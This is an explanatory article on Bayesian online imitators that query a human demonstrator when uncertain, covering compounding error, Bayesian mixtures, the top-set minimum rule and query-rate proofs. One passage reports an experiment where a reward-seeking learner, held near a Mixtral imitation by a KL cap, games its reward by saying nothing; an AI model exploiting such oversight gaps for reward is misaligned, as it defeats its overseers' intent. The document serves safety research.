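# Bayesian online imitators that ask the human demonstrator when they are uncertain

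## Background: imitation, histories and Bayesian mixtures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from examples of how someone else, the demonstrator, acts. The program, called the imitator, gets a record of situations and what the demonstrator did in each, and it tries to act the same way. It gets no score and no statement of the goal. The demonstrator can be a person or a program that people already trust. Engineers have used imitation learning to build self-driving cars, robot arms and game players.

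A Bayesian online imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted so far. It acts when the plausible models agree. Otherwise it makes a query, which means it lets the demonstrator choose the action and learns from that choice. It is "online" because it keeps learning while it operates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed this design most fully in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They proved limits on how often the imitator queries and, addressing an older concern, on how far events can drift from the course they would have taken with the demonstrator in charge.

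### Why small errors compound

The simplest way to imitate a demonstrator is behaviour cloning, which trains a predictor on the demonstrator's recorded actions and then lets the predictor act. Ordinary prediction theory assumes that the cases a predictor meets in use come from the same source as its training cases. An imitator breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. For example, a cloned driver that strays half a metre towards the verge sees a view of the road that the careful demonstrator never encountered. It has no training examples for that view, so it is more likely to err again and move even further from the views it trained on.

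*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how quickly an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the imitator errs with probability ε per step while it stays in situations the demonstrator would have reached. At each step it has a chance of at most about ε of going astray for the first time, after which it may err on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes per run is therefore at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator would average 0.1 mistakes per run if it stayed in the demonstrator's situations, but the bound is 10.

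The bound reflects a real effect, not just loose arithmetic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each term of a sequence from the previous term, but in use has only its own previous output as input. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For the same T and ε, this is about 4.7, nearly fifty times the naive figure.

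Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), puts the imitator in control during training. The demonstrator labels each situation that results with the action they would have taken, and the imitator retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, ε is the imitator's error rate in situations it brings about itself. The extra cost then falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if one mistake can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

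*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traced part of the quadratic growth in T to the way people trained and analysed cloners. It used the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. With this loss, if the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the error of plain cloning grows only linearly with T, and does not grow at all if the total reward at stake stays fixed. For demonstrators who randomise, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case.

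Imitation errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error exponential in T even when the physical system is stable and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. With a finite set of actions, the growth is polynomial at worst. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues chooses from a finite set, so it falls under this milder case.

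Compounding errors are still a problem in robotics. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked what happens after an error enters a robot's sequence of actions. Where the results were clear, amplification was common and stability uncommon. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly because standard imitation does not reliably produce it. Most current robot policies predict several actions at once, which reduces compounding. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found on a suite of 90 simulated tasks that a policy choosing one action at a time does as well if it uses a slightly old observation.

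### Environments that never restart

These results all assume that the task comes in episodes of fixed length and that the world returns to a fresh starting point after each one. Steps within an episode depend on one another, but whole episodes are independent draws from one distribution, so ordinary statistics apply and we can define an average error over many episodes. DAgger needs this assumption too, because the imitator goes out on new runs in each training round.

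Cohen and colleagues illustrate the limits of the convention with two cases. A driving agent's environment restarts if the agent gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. In the second case, a sales representative at a software company emails potential clients, and nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. With a good enough simulator, the imitator could practise on simulated clients, but no simulation will anticipate everything that real clients need.

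Without restarts, a division into training and deployment phases is hard to justify. Deployment situations may have little in common with the training data, and the imitator cannot start over to collect better data. It therefore has to be able to ask the demonstrator for help as long as it runs, and at best it will ask less and less often. The horizon T also stops being a natural quantity. A guarantee that worsens in proportion to T is of little use to a system with no planned end. A better guarantee is that total error stays finite over an unlimited lifetime, which Bayesian prediction provides.

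### Policies, environments and histories

At each step t, either the demonstrator or the imitator takes an action a_t, and the world returns an observation o_t. A marker q_t is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The history before step t is the list of all earlier triples of action, observation and marker. A policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. Both can change over time and can depend on the whole history. In textbook treatments, a "state" summarizes everything that matters about the past. Here the whole history is the state, so no state ever occurs twice.

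A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps. Suppose the sales representative offers a discount with probability 0.3, the client then asks for details with probability 0.8, the representative sends a contract with probability 0.5, and the client signs with probability 0.6. That history has probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072. If an imitator replaces the representative and offers the discount with probability 0.4 but is otherwise identical, the probability becomes 0.096. The client's factors are the same in both products, so their ratio, 4 to 3, depends only on the policies. An imitator therefore has to predict only the representative and needs no model of the client. The probability of an event, such as "the client leaves within fifty messages", is the sum of the probabilities of all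 the histories in which it happens.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart the imitator's and demonstrator's distributions over histories are. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

In a simple example, every reply to a client is either ordinary or insulting. The demonstrator insults the client with probability 0.001 and the imitator with probability 0.1. With the imitator as the first argument, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. With the demonstrator first, it is about 0.10. The first figure is larger because it averages over what the imitator does, so it is large when the imitator often does something the demonstrator almost never does. If the demonstrator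 never insulted anyone, it would be infinite. Omissions increase it much less: if the demonstrator makes a joke one time in ten and the imitator never jokes, the divergence with the imitator first is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Cohen and colleagues state their guarantee with the imitator first. The imitator may leave out things the demonstrator would have done, but it should not introduce things the demonstrator would not have done.

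### Mixing many models

The Bayesian part begins with a list of candidate policies, either finite or countably infinite (so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Each policy gets a positive prior weight, its probability before any data, and the weights sum to 1. One very broad list contains every computer program that computes a policy, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that countability rules out families with a continuous parameter, such as coins of every possible bias.

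Whenever the demonstrator makes a choice, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. Suppose three models of the sales representative differ in how often the representative offers a discount.

| Model | Chance of a discount | Prior weight | Chance of full price | Product | Posterior weight |
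|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The representative quotes full price. The products sum to 0.43, and dividing each by 0.43 gives the last column. This observation moves the strict model from last place to first, and a second full-price quote would raise its weight to 0.63. The imitator makes this update only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action, because the imitator's own actions provide no evidence about the demonstrator.

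The sum of the products, 0.43, has a meaning of its own. It is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gave to the observation in advance. The mixture is the weighted average of all the models' predictions, and for a whole sequence x it equals the sum over models of prior weight times the probability that the model gives to x. No term in that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If w is the prior weight of the true model, then for every sequence, however long,

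mixture(x) ≥ w × truth(x).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance. Suppose the strict model is true, so w = 0.2. The true probability of two full-price quotes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and multiplying by w gives 0.162. The mixture probability is 0.02 + 0.075 + 0.162 = 0.257, which is larger.

The mixture assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that the truth assigns it, where w is the truth's prior weight. Taking logarithms shows that the truth's log-probability exceeds the mixture's by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. KL(truth ‖ mixture) therefore has the same bound, which *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses to show that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. The bound is 1.6 for w = 0.2 and 13.8 for a prior weight of one in a million. It applies to the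 total over an endless sequence, and the argument does not assume restarts.

Two limits on this result shape the design of the asking imitator. First, it holds for a learner that sees every term of the sequence, but an imitator that mostly acts for itself sees the demonstrator choose only when it queries. Second, dominance bounds the mixture's probabilities only from below. In the example, the strict representative offers two discounts in a row with probability 0.01, but the mixture gives that sequence probability 0.397 because the generous model begins with half the weight. A program that sampled its actions from the mixture could do things forty times as often as the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a more cautious rule, which gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported model gives it.

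All of this assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list, an assumption called realizability. If the truth is missing, w is zero and the inequality reduces to the statement that a probability is not negative. The assumption is common in imitation theory, and Foster and colleagues make it too. Cohen and colleagues concede that it will often fail, since a computational model of a person never quite matches the person. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning error grew strongly with the horizon when the imitator's policy class could not represent the demonstrator, whereas Foster and colleagues had seen little growth on similar tasks where it could. The later paper suggests that this mismatch may contribute more to compounding error than a shortage of data does.

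### Where the idea came from

In a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen asked whether fast, numerous copies of human behaviour could do the work people hoped to get from more dangerous kinds of advanced AI. The post imagined a group of people in a house with a computer and a learner that picks the single most probable model of what they type. At some point, the operators would freeze that model and run it. The plan did not yet include queries, but in the comments Cohen described a variant that calls the humans in whenever it expects to learn enough from their answer.

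The cautious rule comes from a different source, the "pessimistic agent" that Cohen and Marcus Hutter published in 2020. This reward-seeking learner plans for the worst case among its well-supported models. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda applied the same caution to imitation in a 2021 preprint, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter defend the broader hope of the 2019 post against six published arguments that imitators of humans could cause human extinction.

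## How the imitator decides whether to act or ask

At every step, Cohen and colleagues' imitator does a short calculation to decide whether to act or query the demonstrator. The inputs are the history so far, the candidate models with their posterior weights, and a number between 0 and 1 called alpha (α), which the programmer sets in advance.

### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the demonstrator can go left or right, and three models of the demonstrator remain in play.

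| Model | Posterior weight | Chance of left | Chance of right | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60/0.60 = 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35/0.95 = 0.37 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05/1.00 = 0.05 |

The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and works down the ranking, adding up the weights as it goes. It divides each model's weight by the running total, which includes that model, to get the share in the last column. The models with a share of at least α form the top set, and the imitator ignores the rest for this step. In symbols, if W₁ ≥ W₂ ≥ W₃ and so on are the ranked weights, the model in place n belongs to the top set when

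Wₙ ≥ α × (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ).

With α = 0.1, A and B are in the top set and C is not. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top-set model gives it, so it goes left with probability 0.5 (from model B) and right with probability 0.3 (from model A). These add up to only 0.8 because A and B disagree. The imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability, 0.2, which is the query probability θ.

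With α = 0.04, C joins the top set. C gives left probability 0, so the lowest probability for left drops to 0, while the lowest for right stays at 0.3. The query probability rises to 0.7. Although C has only one twentieth of the total weight, the imitator no longer chooses left on its own. Adding a model to the top set can lower the probability that the imitator takes an action, but can never raise it.

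When the imitator queries, the demonstrator only has to act, not explain the choice or estimate any probabilities. If the demonstrator goes left, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.71 for A, 0.29 for B and 0 for C. C's weight then stays at 0, because each update multiplies the current weight. If A and B make the same predictions at the next step, the query probability is 0.2 with either value of α.

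An answer can also make the next query more likely. If the demonstrator goes right instead, the weights become 0.44, 0.43 and 0.12. C's share exceeds 0.1, so C enters the top set even with α = 0.1, and the query probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

The share shrinks with each place down the ranking, so the top set always consists of the highest-ranked models, with no gaps. It is never empty, because the leading model's share is 1. The model in place n has n − 1 models above it that weigh at least as much, so its share is at most 1/n, and the top set can hold at most 1/α models. Setting α = 1 leaves only the most probable model, as Cohen proposed in a 2019 forum post.

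The top models together determine the probabilities, and the imitator samples only the action. Cohen explained this in reply to a reader of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the work in 2021. The reader had understood the imitator to pick one of the top models at random and follow it. An imitator that did this would always have an action ready, so it would never have a reason to ask. The actual imitator acts without asking when the top models agree that the demonstrator is choosing by coin flip, because the lowest probabilities they give to each action then add up to 1.

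### Why the lowest probability and not the average

An imitator that instead sampled its actions from the Bayesian mixture would never ask, because the mixture's probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the mixture gives left a probability of 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.595 and right 0.405. The imitator would also take some actions more often than the demonstrator does, as with the sales representative's discounts. If C is the true model, the demonstrator never goes left, but the imitator would do so with probability 0.595.

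The lowest probability cannot overshoot like this while the true model is in the top set, because the minimum over the set is never larger than the true model's probability. The imitator can then only underestimate the probability of an action, and it asks the human with the missing probability. This protection does not apply when the true model is outside the top set. With α = 0.1, if C is true, the imitator goes left half the time without asking, which is hardly better than the mixture.

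The average's overshoot can matter even when it is very small, as it might be once the data have moved most of the weight onto good models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explained why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They studied a reward-seeking learner whose designers keep it near a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person by capping the KL divergence from the learner to the imitation. In a new situation, the imitation has no data to rule out actions the person would never take, so it has to leave some probability on them. The learner can find those actions and exploit them for reward.

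If a person never presses a certain button and a mixture gives pressing it a probability of 0.005, the mixture looks like an excellent imitation, because KL(person ‖ mixture) is only about 0.005. But for a learner that presses the button with probability 0.005, KL(learner ‖ mixture) is zero while KL(learner ‖ person) is infinite.

The researchers also tried this with Mixtral, a language model that predicts text. The learner wrote the teacher's side of a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's side, and the learner earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A fixed limit on total KL divergence per chat restricted how far the learner could depart from Mixtral's predictions. With a limit of 20, the learner settled on saying nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, it did this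 some of the time. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 chats (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher so unresponsive. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture, so this is indirect support for the argument.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the minimum's probabilities never exceed the person's, so a policy within a given KL budget of the minimum is within the same budget of the person. A cap relative to the minimum also forbids whatever the person might never do, whereas a cap relative to the mixture forbids only what the person is known never to do.

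### Why the true model stays in the top set

Everything so far depends on the true model being in the top set. It might not be, because a demonstrator who chooses at random can have a run of unusual choices that makes a wrong model look better. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues limits this risk. If the true model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it is in the top set at every step, however long the imitator runs. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this probability is at least 99%.

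The proof tracks z, which is 1 divided by the true model's current posterior weight. It starts at 1/w and rises whenever the evidence goes against the true model. While z is below 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, so the true model must be in the top set, because the running total in the membership rule is at most 1.

Now consider how z changes in one step. If the imitator acts for itself, the weights stay as they are, and so does z. If it queries, the demonstrator chooses action a with the true probability p(a). Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by p(a) and divides it by m(a), the probability that the mixture gave to a. So z becomes z × m(a)/p(a). The expected new value is the sum of these outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

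sum over a of p(a) × z × m(a)/p(a) = z × (sum over a of m(a)) ≤ z.

The p(a) cancels, leaving the sum of the mixture's probabilities over the actions the demonstrator might take. This sum is at most 1, so z never rises on average. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

The three-model example illustrates this. If B is the true model, z starts at 1/0.35, or 2.86. The demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability, and z rises to 3.40 after left or falls to 2.31 after right, so its average is still 2.86. If C is the true model, the demonstrator always goes right, and z falls from 20 to 8.1.

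The last step of the proof shows that a positive number that never rises on average is unlikely ever to become large. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a share price. Suppose z were the price of a share, and an investor bought at 1/w, planning to sell if the price ever reached 1/α. A sale would multiply the investor's money by w/α. If the chance of a sale were greater than α/w, the investor would profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. The chance that z ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w, which proves the theorem. Bengio and colleagues describe the bound as tight, meaning that no smaller one holds in general.

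The proof doesn't depend on the environment, the number of steps or the other models on the list. But it does require the demonstrator to have drawn every action that changes the weights, since otherwise p(a) would not cancel. The imitator therefore must not learn from its own actions. With α = 0.1 and B as the true model, the imitator goes left 0.5/0.8 of the time, or 62.5%, when it acts for itself. If it learned from those actions, the average value of z after such an update would be 0.625 × 3.40 + 0.375 × 2.31, or 2.99, up from 2.86, and the true model would lose weight to A on average. This would happen at most steps, since here the imitator acts for itself four times as often as it queries.

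If the true model leaves the top set, it may never return, because the weights change only after queries, and queries happen only when top-set models disagree. If the remaining models agree about everything, the imitator stops asking and keeps making the same mistakes.

### Choosing alpha when w is unknown

By Theorem 2, setting α below δ × w, where w is the prior weight of the true model, keeps the chance of ever losing that model below δ. But the programmers don't know w because they don't know which model is true. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w and accept that somebody has to estimate w. They give no general method for estimating it, since the answer depends on the prior.

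The theorem gives a strong guarantee only when α is well below w, the true model's prior weight. If the weights in the example are prior weights and C is the true model, then w = 0.05. With α = 0.04, C begins in the top set, but the theorem guarantees only a 20% chance that it will stay there permanently. With α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* include a more drastic case, in which ten billion models have equal prior weight and have predicted the demonstrator equally well so far. With α = 0.0001, the top set holds 10,000 of them. The rule breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true model has about a one in a million chance of being included. If the 10,000 then all predict the same disastrous action at the same moment, the imitator takes it without asking. If α is below one in ten billion, all the models are in the top set,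 and the true model's different prediction leads to a query. To guarantee with 99% probability that the true model stays in the top set, α has to be below one in a trillion.

w is easy to calculate when the list is finite and the weights are equal. But if the prior halves for each extra bit of program length, a small misjudgment of length causes a large error in w. If the shortest program that matches the demonstrator is 20 bits longer than the programmers think, they overestimate w by a factor of about a million, which is too large for a margin of "a few orders of magnitude" to cover.

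Cohen pointed out in the same comments that, because this is the only guess needed, the programmers do not have to list the traps the imitator might fall into or estimate how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each one. They can also err on the side of safety by choosing a very small α. A smaller α leads to more queries, because the models in a larger top set disagree more often, and it also raises the limit that Theorem 1 puts on querying.

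Bengio and colleagues measured the effect of α in a related setting. In their simulation, an agent picks one of ten actions on each of up to 25 turns. Each action gives a random reward whose average depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which makes 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent. A guardrail forms the top set of theories and blocks any action whose risk is too high under at least one of them. It uses the highest risk in the top set for the same reason that the imitator uses the lowest action probability.

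The experiment ran 10,000 games per setting. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. Caution about the top set therefore gave no clear advantage over averaging in this game.

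They also checked how often the highest risk in the top set was at least as great as the true risk. For larger α this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The agent in this game had nobody to ask, so it lost any action the guardrail blocked, and the game ended if all ten were blocked. An imitator with a demonstrator on call makes more queries when α is small, instead of losing actions.

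### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated high-end travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client needs a restaurant for the evening, the demonstrator, who handles client relations, sends four yes-or-no answers to the team that finds one. They specify whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and look good on Instagram. Because the clients like variety, she chooses partly at random, by intuition, and could not write down the probabilities she uses.

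In each model of the demonstrator, the chance of a yes for each client and feature is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve chances give 3¹², or 531,441, possible models, one of which is true. At each step, client 1 needs a restaurant with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise nobody needs anything, and every model predicts that the demonstrator does nothing.

A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star, for example, quits the first time a recommendation lacks one. Such clients make the simulation a good illustration of the minimum rule. If all the models start with equal weight, their average gives "no star" a probability of 1/3, so an imitator that sampled from the average would soon lose this client. The true model gives "no star" a probability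 of 0, so the minimum over the top set is also 0 as long as that set includes the true model.

The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴, which puts every model on the list in the top set at the start. For every feature, some models give "no" a probability of 0, so the only recommendation the imitator can make without asking is yes on all four features, with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1/81. It therefore begins by querying in 80 of every 81 decisions. By step 1,000 of one run, the top models' probabilities were much closer together. For client 2, the best-supported model gave a probability of 0.222 to recommending a starred and photogenic restaurant with neither vegetarian options nor local specialities. The lowest probability from any model in the top set was 0.111, so the imitator used that.

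Each run lasted 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit. It queried the demonstrator on about 1.5% of all steps, but on about 4% of the steps that required a decision, because a client needs a restaurant in only 3/8 of steps, or about 12,288 per run.

A rough calculation explains why the number of queries is about 500. Suppose the demonstrator asks for vegetarian options one time in three, and a rival model predicts two times in three. Each yes doubles the rival's weight relative to the true model, and each no halves it. On average there are two noes for every yes, so the rival's relative weight halves once every three answers. To leave the top set, the rival must become about 10¹⁴ times less probable than the true model, which takes around 47 halvings, or 140 answers. With three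 clients, this comes to about 420 queries. The real total is somewhat higher, probably because a client often has several uncertain features and the imitator keeps asking until it has settled the last of them. By the same reasoning, an α of 10⁻⁷ would have roughly halved the number of queries.

The simulation shows that the imitator behaves as designed under favourable conditions. The true model is on the list by construction, and the clients' requests arrive at random, regardless of what the imitator has recommended before. The simulation does not test how the imitator performs when no model fits the demonstrator exactly.

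### What a computer can run

If the list contains every program that computes a policy, no computer can run the imitator, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the program-length prior but listing only programs that run in linear time, meaning that their running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the history. This makes the imitator computable.

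The imitator can find the top set with a finite search, even though the list of models is infinite, because the membership rule only compares the models' weights with one another. It goes through the programs in order of length and keeps track of the greatest weight found so far. A program's weight, before rescaling, never exceeds its prior weight. Once the programs are so long that their prior weights are less than α times the greatest weight found, neither they nor any longer programs can be in the top set, so the search can stop.

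An imitator can be computable and still be far from practical. If the shortest program that matches the demonstrator is a thousand bits long, the imitator has to search about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bit strings to find it. The travel agency avoids this problem because its models split into twelve independent parts, so the computer has to track only 36 probabilities.

Sampling, the usual way to approximate a posterior, is a poor way to find the top set. A model with weight 0.05 turns up about once in 20 samples. With an α like the one in the travel agency example, a model with a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴ can be in the top set and block an action, but finding it would take around 10¹⁴ samples. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues consider the top set much harder to approximate than the posterior.

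Another option is to train several neural networks and treat them as the top set. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible kinds of model. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* pointed out that networks trained in the same way may share the same mistakes. If they do, they would agree on a wrong action and the imitator would not ask. Cohen accepted the point and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

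## How often it asks: the bound and the demonstrator's prior weight

An imitator that queried at every step would copy the demonstrator perfectly and save nobody any work. Cohen and colleagues therefore need a limit on querying before their other guarantees mean much, and Theorem 1 supplies it. Let θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on be the query probabilities at successive steps, |A| the number of available actions, and w the prior weight of the true model. Then, on average over everything that might happen,

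θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum runs over an unlimited lifetime, and s does not depend on the environment. The theorem requires the true model to be on the list, but it holds even if that model drops out of the top set or α is at least w. An imitator that has dropped the true model from its top set and stopped asking also satisfies the bound, so a falling number of queries is a good sign only in combination with Theorem 2.

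### What a finite sum of cubes allows

Cubing makes small numbers much smaller, so the imitator can keep asking forever without using up s. Suppose the query probability at step t is 1/√t. The cubes are 1, 0.35, 0.19, 0.125 and so on, and they add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run. The probabilities themselves add up to about 2√t by step t, which grows without limit and means roughly 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. A query probability that fell only as fast as 1/t^(1/3) would break the bound, because its cubes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

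The theorem also doesn't restrict when the imitator queries. It could act alone for a billion steps and then query at every step for a month, provided the cubes add up to less than s on average. This would be reasonable if something new happened after the billionth step.

The people on call will care more about the number of queries than about cubes. The expected number of queries in t steps is the expected sum of the first t query probabilities. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes, and the average of the cubes is at most s/t. So the average query probability is at most the cube root of s/t, and multiplying by t gives

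expected queries in t steps ≤ t^(2/3) × s^(1/3).

If s were 1,000, the imitator would make at most 100,000 queries in a million steps (one step in ten) and at most ten million in a billion steps (one in a hundred). The bound is uninformative until t exceeds s, because at t = s it equals t, and the imitator cannot query more than once per step. It guarantees an average of at most one query per hundred steps only once t reaches a million times s.

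In practice s is enormous. With w = 0.001, α = 0.00001 and ten actions, it is about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

### The proof: averages of the top models

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which a predictor sees every symbol of a sequence drawn from the true model and never has to ask. The predictor ranks the models by posterior weight and averages the predictions of the top n in proportion to their weights. This amounts to using only the model with the most posterior weight when n = 1, and the full Bayesian mixture when n has no limit. Cohen and colleagues show that for every n, the expected sum of the average's squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most 6/w + 3. They adapted the argument from *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005), which proved a similar result for n = 1.

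The difficulty is that the top n models change as data come in. In the sales representative example, the generous, even and strict models have prior weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With n = 1, the generous model leads with 0.5. If the representative offers a discount, the generous model still leads, with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If she quotes full price, the strict model leads, with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. These two leading weights add up to 0.58. The normalizer is the ratio of this sum to the 0.5 before the choice, which is 1.16, so it exceeds 1 by 0.16. The full mixture has no such excess, because it includes the same models before and after the choice.

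The expected sum of the excesses over the whole sequence is at most 1/w. For any sequence x, let R(x) be the sum of the n largest products of a model's prior weight and the probability it gives to x. R(x) is at least w times the true probability of x, because the true model's product is one of the candidates. The excess after x is the total of R over all one-symbol continuations of x, minus R(x), all divided by R(x). To get the expected excess at each step, we weight the excess after each x by the true probability of x, which is at most R(x)/w. The expected excess is therefore at most 1/w times the difference between the total of R over all sequences one symbol longer and its total over all sequences of the current length. When we add these differences over all steps, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the last total minus the first. The last total is at most 1, because R(x) never exceeds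 the mixture's probability for x, and those probabilities sum to 1.

Dividing by the normalizer turns the leading weights into proper probabilities, which in the example are 0.69 for a discount and 0.31 for full price. The KL divergence from the truth to these rescaled predictions, summed over all steps, is at most ln(1/w) + 1/w. The ln(1/w) term comes from dominance, as it does for the mixture, and the 1/w term comes from the normalizer.

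The top-n average itself predicts something else, namely the generous model's own 0.8 and 0.2. But it is close to the rescaled prediction. Before rescaling, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.36, and both predictions differ from them by a total of 0.16, the excess. Over an endless sequence, then, each of these gaps adds up to at most 1/w. Squared differences between probabilities never exceed the KL divergence, so the proof can combine all three quantities, which gives 6/w + 3. (The last line of the arithmetic is slightly off for 1/w between about 6 and 29. At 1/w = 14, for example, the terms add up to 87.8, and the formula gives 87. Changing the 3 to a 4 repairs it, and for small w the change makes no practical difference.)

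### From averages to the minimum, and from squares to cubes

The imitator uses the minimum prediction over the top set, and any one model can determine that minimum, so every model in the set has to be nearly right. The average over the top n models combines the average over the top n − 1 with the prediction of model n, which is weighted by its share of the n models' total weight. If that share is small, model n can be far off even when both averages are accurate. For example, if the share is 0.05 and both averages are within 0.01 of the truth, model n can still be wrong by 0.39.

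In general, recovering one model's prediction from the two averages multiplies squared errors by up to 1/share². Top-set models have shares of at least α, so this factor is at most 1/α². There are at most 1/α such models, which brings the factor to 1/α³. Splitting the squares contributes another factor of 4, which turns 6/w + 3 into 24/w + 12. Theorem 6 therefore bounds the total squared error of the minimum by (24/w + 12)/α³.

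Adding the terms more carefully would not remove the cubic dependence on 1/α. If the top set holds 1/α models of equal weight, their shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., α, and the sum of 1/share² is still about a third of 1/α³. A bound with a milder dependence on α would need a different argument. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence unfortunate and are unsure whether anyone can improve it. They describe their own path to it as "fairly circuitous".

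The last step of the argument returns to the imitator, which observes the demonstrator's choices only when it queries. Cohen and colleagues treat the complete history of query markers, actions and observations as the sequence to predict. All the candidate models assign the same probabilities to queries, to the imitator's own actions and to the world's responses. They can differ only on the demonstrator's choice after a query, so a timestep contributes its squared error only with probability θ.

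For each action, the error is the gap between the demonstrator's probability and the minimum. These gaps add up to θ by the definition of θ. There are |A| of them, so their squares add up to at least θ²/|A|, and each step contributes at least θ × θ²/|A|. Multiplying by |A| gives Theorem 1.

The extra θ appears because the imitator learns only from queries. At θ = 0.01 it queries the demonstrator about once every hundred steps, so a disagreement that takes 50 observed choices to settle lasts for about 5,000 steps.

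### Why the bound contains 1/w and not its logarithm

The Bayesian mixture's total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true model's prior weight. Ray Solomonoff proved this in 1978, and Poland and Hutter restate it for general lists of models. Their bound for prediction from the best single model is 21/w. With a prior weight of one in a million, the two bounds are 13.8 and 21 million.

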